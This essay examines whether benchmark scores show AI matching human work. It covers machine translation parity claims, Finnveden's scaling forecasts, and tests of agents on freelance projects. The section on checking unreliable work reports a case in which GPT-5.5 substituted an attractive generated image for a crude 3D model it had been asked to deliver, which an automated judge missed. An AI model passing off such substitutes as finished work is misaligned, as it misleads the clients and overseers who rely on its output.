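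The evidence therefore supports predictions about how models compare with each other much better than predictions about whether they match people. If a new model leads on 30 technical benchmarks, it will probably also beat older models on the thirty-first, though the predicted score may be off by several points. Predicting whether it will match people on that benchmark requires a human score, or good reason to think that people and models find the same things hard. That assumption holds reasonably well for technical questions with definite answers. For everyday judgement, dealing with people and most of the activities that benchmarks leave out, it either fails or nobody has checked it.

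Someone interested in one job can avoid most of this. A firm could list the kinds of request its customer service staff handle, draw 59 at random and compare a model with the staff on each. If the model matched the staff on all 59, the firm could be 95% confident that the model would match them on at least 95% of the list, without assuming anything about a common factor.

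## A parity claim followed to the end: machine translation

In March 2018, a Microsoft team claimed that its machine translation system had reached parity with professional translators, based on ratings of sentences judged one at a time. Other researchers challenged the claim within months, and a yearly contest still compares the best systems with human translations. The case therefore shows how well a parity claim holds up as test conditions change.

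Most sentences have several good translations, so translations can't be scored against an answer key. People have to judge the quality of each one, and they judge the human translator's work in the same way as the machine's.

### The 2018 claim

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) used 2,001 sentences of Chinese news from the 2017 edition of WMT, the yearly translation contest. Bilingual crowdworkers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, in random order. They used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The researchers mixed in some deliberately damaged translations to catch careless workers.

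They defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the scores of the machine's translations and those of the human ones.

| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best new system | 69.0 |
| Human translators working from scratch | 68.5 |
| People correcting Google Translate's output | 67.3 |
| Best system in the 2017 contest | 62.3 |
| The contest's own human translation | 62.1 |
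| Google Translate | 54.1 |

Failing to find a difference does not establish equality, as the comparison of human baselines showed, but a shortage of ratings was not the main problem here. The researchers pooled at least 1,827 ratings per translation, enough to distinguish the from-scratch human translation from the corrected one, which scored only 1.2 points lower. Nearly the same workers rated the same sentences in three rounds, so the pool is weaker than its size suggests. Still, Microsoft's system also tied with the from-scratch translation on three other samples of sentences. If the workers had noticed a sizeable gap, the test would probably have detected it, but the critics doubted that the workers could notice one under these conditions.

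The result also depended on which human translation served as the baseline. Microsoft's system scored almost seven points higher than the contest's own human translation, which Hassan and colleagues knew contained errors. They based their parity claim on the highest-scoring of the three human translations instead. They also said that parity didn't mean the machine was better than people or free of errors, and that the result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text.

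### Whole articles instead of single sentences

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) suspected that the raters had missed errors because they saw each sentence without its context. They hired professional translators with an average of almost 14 years' experience and showed them Microsoft's translation and the human one side by side. Four translators compared both versions with the Chinese original and chose the one that conveyed its meaning better. Another four saw only the English and chose the better-written text. Both groups judged single sentences and whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences.

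The table shows their choices, as percentages calculated from the published counts.

| | Human better | Machine better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 41 | 50 | 9 |
| Meaning, whole articles | 52 | 37 | 11 |
| English, single sentences | 51 | 32 | 17 |
| English, whole articles | 50 | 22 | 28 |

Microsoft's result held when professionals judged the meaning of single sentences. They chose the machine translation slightly more often than the human one, though the difference was not significant. But when they read whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation.

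One six-sentence article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees one of these names in a single sentence may accept it, but someone reading the article would think it was about three different apps. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, whereas a human translator can read the whole article first.

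The experiment was small. The 200 judgments of meaning in whole articles covered only 50 articles, and the raters' agreement was not far above chance, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.13 and 0.32.

This result challenges the premise that tested tasks represent untested ones. The 2018 test measured how well isolated sentences were translated, but people who read news need translated articles. The result also means that a day's translation work is more than a series of sentence-length tasks, because whether one sentence is right can depend on another several lines earlier.

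### Chinese news that began as English

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, objected to the test sentences. Only half of the 2,001 sentences came from news written in Chinese. The other half came from English news that the contest's organisers had arranged to have translated into Chinese, so Microsoft's system and the human translators were turning it back into English.

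Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which should make it easier for a machine to translate. In samples of equal length, the ratio of distinct words to total words was 13% higher in the sentences from Chinese news than in the translated ones.

To find out whether this mattered, Toral and colleagues had five people rank the Microsoft, Google and human translations of 503 sentences. The raters saw the sentences in order, each with the ones before and after it. The researchers converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, which rates competitors by how often they beat each other. On text originally in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's 1.20, a significant difference. On text originally in English, Microsoft's scored 1.06 and the human translation 0.77, but that difference was not significant.

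Microsoft's own ratings showed the same pattern. When the researchers analysed only the sentences originally written in Chinese, they found that the crowdworkers had rated the human translation significantly higher, by about five points out of 100. Including the easier half of the sentences had hidden this difference. This is hard to reconcile with Läubli and colleagues' result for single sentences, which also used only Chinese originals. Both studies, however, found the human translation better when raters had context.

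The half that began as English favoured the machine, and its human baseline was also weak. One human translation reads "Take a look of the astounding architecture of the Los Angeles Central Library". Another describes a loft makeover without mentioning the loft. Toral and colleagues suspected that the translators were inexperienced or had badly corrected a machine's output.

### Expert raters and crowd ratings

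Two of Toral and colleagues' raters were professional translators, and the other three were bilingual language-technology researchers. On Chinese originals, the professionals rated the human translation 1.05 points higher than Microsoft's on the TrueSkill scale. The researchers rated it only 0.38 points higher, which was not significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more (0.25 against 0.13).

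The comparison is only suggestive because it used so few raters, but it shows how the choice of raters can affect a parity claim. Raters who miss subtle errors give good and mediocre translations similar scores, which makes a finding of parity more likely under Microsoft's definition. Whether a human baseline is fair therefore depends on the raters as well as the translators.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of human evaluation, found that systems rank differently when experts mark errors in the translations than when crowdworkers rate the translations. WMT now uses two methods based on marking errors. In the stricter one, MQM, professional translators record the type and severity of each error, and a formula converts these into penalty points. In the other, ESA, raters mark errors as minor or major and then give the passage a score from 0 to 100.

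### The 2025 contest

Toral and colleagues recommended testing on text originally written in the source language, having professional translators rate whole documents, and using human translations that experienced professionals had made from scratch. The 2025 contest met most of these conditions (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Every source text was in its original language, translation agencies produced the human translations, and raters saw each passage in context, but only some of the raters were professional translators.

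The organisers also made the test harder. For news, social media and speech, they kept the documents that a program predicted would be hardest to translate. This may put machines at a disadvantage, though hard texts are difficult for human translators too.

The contest had human translations for 15 language pairs. Korean and Japanese-to-Chinese scores are MQM penalties, so those closer to zero are better.

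| Translation | Human | Best system | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | Selected crowdworkers |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | University linguists, researchers and students |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | Microsoft's translators and linguists |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | Selected crowdworkers |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | University linguists, researchers and students |
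| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | Selected crowdworkers |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | University linguists, researchers and students |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | Selected crowdworkers |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | Selected crowdworkers |
| English to Korean | −1.9 | −2.5 | Professional translators |
| Japanese to Chinese | −3.5 | −4.4 | Professional translators |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | Selected crowdworkers |
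| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | Microsoft's translators and linguists |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | Professional translators |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Professional translators |

The best system was significantly ahead of the human translation in nine pairs and significantly behind in five, with no significant difference in Korean. Comparing one human translation with the best of about 18 systems favours the machines somewhat, since one of them may score well by chance. But chance can't explain the overall result, because a single system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched or beat the human translation in ten pairs.

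The results differ by type of rater. In the four pairs rated only by professional translators, no system was significantly better than the human translation, and in three the human translation was significantly better. In the nine pairs rated by crowdworkers or by the university's linguists, researchers and students, the best system beat the human translation in eight. We would expect this pattern from Toral and colleagues' comparison of raters, but it doesn't prove that the raters caused it. The languages also differ, and models have probably seen much less Icelandic and Estonian than Russian or German. Different agencies translated into different languages, so the Russian human translation may have been poor.

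The Serbian results show how much scores can depend on the rater. A machine translation researcher with experience in human translation marked the errors in 40 documents again. The official raters had given GPT-4.1 a score of 93.8 on these documents and the human translation 86.8. The researcher gave them 82.8 and 86.9, which reversed their order. Gemini stayed ahead of the human translation, but its lead shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5. Although this was only one person's opinion, the researcher also found that the official raters had overlooked some nonexistent words and marked correct passages as wrong.

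### What a win means

In Maasai, the machine's higher score is almost no evidence that it translates as well as a person. Gemini beat the human translation by 0.2 points out of 100, but both scored below 10, and Kocmi and colleagues call the translations largely unusable. Systems often wrote Swahili instead of Maasai. The low human score suggests a problem with the human translation or the ratings, because a competent translation should score far higher. The raters' scores for the same passages were only weakly correlated (0.17).

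A system can also beat the human translation on average and still make mistakes that a good translator would avoid. Machines had their largest lead in Russian, at almost 13 points. Yet on a separate set of difficult English-to-Russian examples, even the best systems copied English word order, misused verb forms and translated set phrases too literally. Kocmi and colleagues compare these errors to those of beginners on a translation course. At least for a client who would have hired an experienced translator, these systems are not equivalent to a human, despite their scores.

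The best systems also usually scored lowest on speech and highest on fiction. In Estonian, for example, the top system scored 71.0 on speech and 96.8 on fiction. Speech was probably hard because the contest supplied automatic transcripts, which contain errors. The high scores for fiction are less impressive than they look, because the English fiction consisted of two chapters of one amateur story, which the organisers had not selected for difficulty. Raters who look for errors may also give full marks to a translation that contains no mistakes but loses the author's voice.

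### A different human baseline in 2026

For some language pairs, the 2026 contest included two kinds of human translation, one made from scratch and one made by correcting a draft. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranks them with an automatic judge. The corrected translations came first or second in all six pairs that had one. The from-scratch translations ranked between 8th and 20th, averaging 13.3. In Microsoft's test eight years earlier, human raters had scored the from-scratch translation slightly above the corrected one. If the automatic ranking is right, many systems now outperform people translating from scratch, though people correcting a draft are still near the top.

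But automatic judges can be wrong about this. In 2025, the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one, then did considerably worse with human raters. Its developers had used similar automatic judges to train it. The FACET paper leaves the ranking of the human translations to the contest's official human evaluation. Even those scores may not be comparable with earlier ones, because the organisers changed how raters mark errors, as *Pterodactyl* (2026) points out.

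### Seven years later

Microsoft's claim was premature by the stricter tests. The two re-examinations appeared within five months, and both found the human translation better when raters had context and the text was originally Chinese. At least seven years after the claim, in the 2025 contest, systems beat human translations in nine language pairs on original texts shown in context. Some systems may have done so earlier.

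Parity has been harder to show under the condition that professional translators do the rating. Among the language pairs rated only by professionals, systems matched the human translation in one, English to Korean, and that result again rests on the lack of a significant difference. In English to Chinese, ten systems scored higher than the human translation, but the raters were a mix of translators and linguists. The 2025 contest did not include Chinese to English, the direction in which Microsoft had claimed parity.

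## What happened once models neared the ceiling

Translation was one of the eleven categories that Finnveden extrapolated in 2020. He forecast how much more computation models would need to reach near-optimal scores, and what work models with those scores could do. Later models allow a partial check of both forecasts.

### From loss to computation

OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, which was far more than the small ones needed for their size. A trend drawn through model sizes would therefore have understated what a larger, properly trained model could do. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden plotted scores against loss instead, and used a scaling law from OpenAI to estimate the training that a given loss L requires:

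N ≈ 1.35 × 10¹⁴ / L^13.2 and D ≈ 4.24 × 10¹³ / L^9.71.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the computation needed to reach a loss L grows as 1/L^22.9. Ten times as much computation lowers the loss by only about 10%, and a million times as much lowers it by about 45%.

He extended the scores in most categories with both a straight line and an S-curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest at 0.5. He expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above 90%. The S-curves were his middle guess, though he suspected they were slightly pessimistic because the scores showed no sign of levelling off.

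He concluded that near-optimal scores would take at least 1,000 times more computation, which would have cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought that 100,000 to 1 million times more would more likely than not be enough, which would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. He expected better algorithms and cheaper hardware to reduce that cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years.

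On an S-curve, the last few points require the largest increases in scale. In 2023 Finnveden used an updated graph to estimate that the average would reach 90% of the maximum after one more order of magnitude, and 95% after three. If the average followed a single S-curve of that steepness, going from 95% to 99% would take more than four further orders of magnitude.

Such a forecast can change a lot depending on the guessed ceiling. With a ceiling of 94%, the hypothetical model has already passed the 95% mark, but with a ceiling of 100%, it is still about two and a half orders of magnitude short of that mark on the same curve.

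### PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

Finnveden added Google's PaLM to his graph in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), and added PaLM-2 and GPT-4 a year later. The computation in the last column below comes from the 6 × N × D rule, except for GPT-4, where he used an outside estimate.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Computation relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1 |
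| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 8 |
| PaLM-2 | 340 billion (leaked) | 3.6 trillion (leaked) | 23 |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | undisclosed | about 63 |

Even GPT-4 was less than two orders of magnitude above GPT-3, so these models test only the early part of the forecast. The average score was on trend for all three, but many of the individual results were not:

| Category | PaLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
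| SuperGLUE | Above trend | Not reported |
| ANLI | Large gain, much as an S-curve would predict | Not reported |
| Common sense | On trend | Above trend on ARC, a set of school science questions |
| Reading | On trend | Below trend on DROP |
| Text completion | Below trend | On trend on HellaSwag |
| Pronouns | Below trend | Below trend on WinoGrande |
| Factual questions | Below trend | Not reported |

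Finnveden didn't rely much on the average because the weighting of the tests was arbitrary. He also pointed out that PaLM came two years after GPT-3 and should have benefited from better algorithms, which made its result look more like a shortfall. He had a similar doubt about GPT-4, whose average came from four tests that were almost solved.

Between the first forecast and the last update, DeepMind's Chinchilla research changed the scaling law itself. It found that developers had been training models on too little data. Its formula for the part of the loss that better training can remove is

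406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

For PaLM, the first term is about 0.04 and the second about 0.19, so roughly four fifths of the removable loss came from a shortage of data. Once developers balanced model size and data properly, the same amount of computation would produce a lower loss. This moved Finnveden's forecast earlier even before he added any new scores.

The same discovery pushed Cotra's forecast later. Her main estimates start from the number of parameters a model needs, based on the human brain, and a model of a given size now needed more data. When Finnveden changed these assumptions in his copy of her model, the median training computation rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude. In 2020 he had found that her median model size was close to the size at which his benchmarks approached their maximum, and he had counted this as some support for her estimate. The new law implied an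 earlier date for top benchmark scores but a later date for a model of a certain size.

### Whether S-curves can be trusted

A critic of the 2023 update objected that S-curves don't extrapolate neural network performance accurately, and preferred a curve made of several smoothly joined power laws, each with its own steepness. Finnveden replied that his data were too noisy to extend a line from the last few points. But he found it plausible that how fast models improve on random guessing is a poor predictor of how fast they approach the maximum. That would be a serious problem for his forecast, which depends on the approach to the maximum.

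Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested the method directly. Using results from models of 36 sizes, the researchers fitted S-curves to the weaker models and predicted the scores of the stronger ones. For overall scores on MMLU and BIG-bench tasks, predictions one order of magnitude ahead were off by 6 points on average. Individual tasks were harder to predict. More than half of those predictions were off by less than 10%, but some were much worse.

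An error of 6 points matters little when predicting whether a model will score about 50% or about 80%, but it is three times the invented model's lead over people. The errors were also larger for predictions further ahead. The method works reasonably well for near-term averages, but it can't predict when scores on a particular test will reach the ceiling.

### Where the old tests stand

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave scores for only four of the more than 20 tests that Finnveden had been using. He had written in 2022 that newer tests such as MMLU and BIG-bench would be more informative, since nearly solved tests reveal little about better models. His forecast of a near-optimal average is hard to check because developers stopped publishing many of the scores in that average as models neared the ceiling.

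| Test | People | GPT-3 | Later score | Reported for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 95.6% | 79.3% | 92% (Qwen 2.5 32B) | Yes |
| WinoGrande | 94.0% | 77.7% | 87.5% (GPT-4) | Yes |
| SuperGLUE | 89.8 | – | 90.3 (DeBERTa, fine-tuned) | No |
| ANLI, round 3 | No average | – | Under 70% (base models of 2024) | No |

On Finnveden's scale, with the ceiling capped at 100%, the later HellaSwag score is 0.89 and GPT-4's WinoGrande score is 0.77, neither of which is near-optimal by his standard. But all these scores date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well do better.

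### What the scores were supposed to make possible

Finnveden expected a system with near-optimal scores to be quite easy to adapt to customer service, personal assistance, research assistance and routine coding. He thought the benchmarks gave direct evidence about some of the skills involved, such as interpreting ambiguous requests, remembering the answers to many questions, and searching a text and noticing when the answer isn't there so that a person can take over. None of the benchmarks he used tested programming, but GPT-3 already wrote code well enough that he assumed coding ability would improve at a similar rate.

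He also expected that such a system could not automate most of the economy, and thought that even the easier uses might take years to spread. In the comments on the post, he added that nobody would automate a job by describing it to a very powerful model and giving ten examples. He was surprised that the internet hadn't raised research productivity more, and concluded that tools have to be extremely good and general before they speed things up much.

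The natural language processing researcher thought T5 was already a counterexample to any close link between scores and economic change. This fine-tuned model had roughly reached the human score on SuperGLUE by 2020 but had not transformed anything. Finnveden could answer that his forecast was about a model that needed only a few examples of each task, but then the link between scores and useful work depends on how the model got its scores.

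### Professional assignments

GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional assignments, resembles assistant work more closely than SuperGLUE does. Its tasks come from people who average 14 years' experience in their fields, and experts compare a model's work with a professional's without being told which is which. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe models as near human parity on some tasks common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration. This supports Finnveden's expectation for assistant work, at least when someone else has defined the assignment and supplied the material.

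Models have more difficulty with work that nobody has prepared for them. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher picked tasks important to his work and probably difficult for AI, then spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI systems to do each one. One task was to copy an interactive web interface for a complex economic model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made a working interface that fell short of the standard he wanted. No system completed any of his tasks to that standard, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

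*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the experiment to other regular work at the organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

A score of 65% means that a model earned about two thirds of the points on the scoring lists, not that it finished two thirds of the tasks. If a job had five requirements and a model met each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all five only 12% of the time. How much the incomplete work is worth depends on whether a colleague can quickly supply what is missing.

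### Whole freelance projects

Mazeika and colleagues use an all-or-nothing standard. They bought finished projects from freelancers, including the client's instructions, the input files and the delivered work. The final set has 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

An AI agent receives the same instructions and files as the freelancer. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects where a majority judges the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The researchers first tried detailed scoring lists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

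| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best in October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The last three results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which followed less than eight months after the first. The rise is far too large to be luck, but better models may not account for all of it, because the testers had also improved the set-up. Each agent could use more than 30 professional programs on a virtual computer and work for up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticised its work so that it could revise.

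These results fit Finnveden's view that high benchmark scores would not be enough to automate most of the economy. In 2025, about 36% of what agents delivered was incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. One client who asked for an eight-minute video received an eight-second one. The agents did best on sound editing, simple images, written reports, collecting data from websites and code for interactive charts. Several of these tasks resemble the research assistance and routine coding on Finnveden's list.

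The projects don't test his prediction about customer service. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client or working on a team, because they couldn't score it in a standard way. Many of the projects also require drawing or video, while his benchmarks contained only text.

The human side of the comparison is also unusually strong, because freelancers offered samples of their past work and probably left out their weakest. Nobody measured how often a second freelancer, given the same instructions, would match the first. If that rate is 70%, an agent with an automation rate of 70% would already equal a typical freelancer, even though the scale runs to 100%.

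A successful agent can also cost more than a human. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If a client tried it on every project and always spent that much, each accepted result would cost about $950, compared with an average human price of $633. A client who could tell in advance which projects suit the agent would pay much less.

### Missing context and reliability

Hong and colleagues attribute the gap between benchmark scores and economic effects partly to how designers choose test items and how developers train for them, but the way people work also matters.

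Employees know things that nobody has written down, such as which customer is about to leave or why a colleague wrote the code that way. Thomas Kwa of METR lists this unwritten context among the main differences between real work and METR's tasks, which are self-contained and mostly well defined. Missing context probably explains some of the difficulty with Epoch's tasks, which require a model to find out what it needs to know. It explains much less of the failure on freelance projects, because the freelancers had supplied everything the work required.

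The researcher argued in 2020 that most uses that didn't need almost perfect reliability were already possible but were being delayed by something else. The freelance results can't show whether Finnveden's looser standard, an error rate of up to 1%, would be enough, because an agent that fails on 84% of projects is far from meeting it.

Partial success is often worth little. In HRD's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*, Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who worked on the freelance study, gave the example of an AI system that designs a beautiful window with the wrong dimensions, which nobody will pay for.

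People can make up for unreliable work by checking it. Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a freelance project, less than 2% of the median time it took to make. They had the freelancer's version for comparison, so a real client would need longer, but checking would still take little time compared with doing the work. On a short task, such as a question a person can answer in ten seconds, checking a model's answer may take as long as answering the question, so the model saves time only if people can leave most of its answers unchecked.

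People cannot simply hand the checking to another model either. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older agents. The judge then rated 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects as acceptable, nearly three times the share that human evaluators accepted, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture in its place. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this.

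### Accountability

The researcher's second objection was that workers do more than turn inputs into outputs. They also help make rules, explain their decisions in terms of those rules, and answer for their mistakes. When a company automates the work, all the responsibility falls on the people who built or run the system, so they may hold it to a higher standard than they would an employee.

Finnveden accepted this for judges but doubted that it mattered much elsewhere. He said people had automated a great deal over two centuries with machines that couldn't be held accountable, and he asked for a real example outside criminal justice. The researcher disagreed about the history, arguing that when ordinary software makes a mistake, a programmer can find and change the rule that caused it, which isn't possible with a neural network.

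His example was journalism. A model may write an article that readers can't tell from a reporter's, but the reporter also decides what is news, persuades people to talk, judges whom to believe and keeps promises about whether to name them. Finnveden agreed that even a model trained with a million times GPT-3's computation couldn't do this job, but he thought this was because it wouldn't be good enough, whoever was responsible for it.

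The freelance results fit Finnveden's explanation better. The evaluators judged only whether the work was acceptable, not whether an AI system could be held responsible for it, and most of it still failed. Accountability may become the main obstacle once the work is good enough, particularly where a mistake can injure someone or cost a lot of money. But tests of finished work can't show how much of an obstacle it will be.

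### Connecting models to other software

The researcher thought customer service would be difficult to automate mainly because of the software around it. He argued that programmers would have to describe every possible action and company policy in a form that a model could use. Customers might then not need the model at all, because they could track a parcel or cancel an order themselves on a web page.

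Finnveden replied that a model could always fall back on the screens and menus that people use, so connecting it to a company's software could be no harder than learning to use those. This was right in principle, but models were slow to learn. In the 2025 freelance tests, GPT-5 completed about four projects using typed commands and two using a screen. The difference is too small to mean much, but Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models could not yet take full advantage of a screen.

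By 2026, the Center for AI Safety could use ordinary programming agents with one main addition, a tool for seeing the screen, clicking and typing. It didn't have to build a separate connection for each profession, which counts against the researcher's expectation of an enormous engineering effort. His broader point has held up better, since the Center still lists operating professional software among the things agents do worst, and that is a different skill from the sentence understanding that SuperGLUE tests.

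Models already produce routine code in a form that software can use directly, which probably helps explain why programming has gone relatively well. But the amount of code a model writes is a poor measure of what it contributes. Kwa says researchers have to measure the time people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and writing code themselves to find out how much faster they work with a model. He also warns that halving the number of times a person has to step in may not halve the work, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated.

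### Tasks that only look short

The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates on freelance projects stayed level or rose slightly as the human time increased. If a task's difficulty for a model depended mainly on how long it takes a person, the rates should have fallen. The agents could not do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game, but they finished in minutes some programming and digital art that would have taken a person hours.

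OpenAI found something similar on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs. According to Kwa, a job's price didn't predict whether a model would succeed, although price should be a decent guide to the hours involved, and he doesn't know why. But on METR's own software tasks, models clearly do worse on tasks that take people longer. Human time may therefore be a useful guide to model success within one kind of work but a poor one across several.

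This weakens the inference from performance on short test questions to performance on short jobs. A customer service call may last two minutes, about as long as it takes to answer a few reading questions, but only because the representative has already spent weeks learning the company's rules and software.
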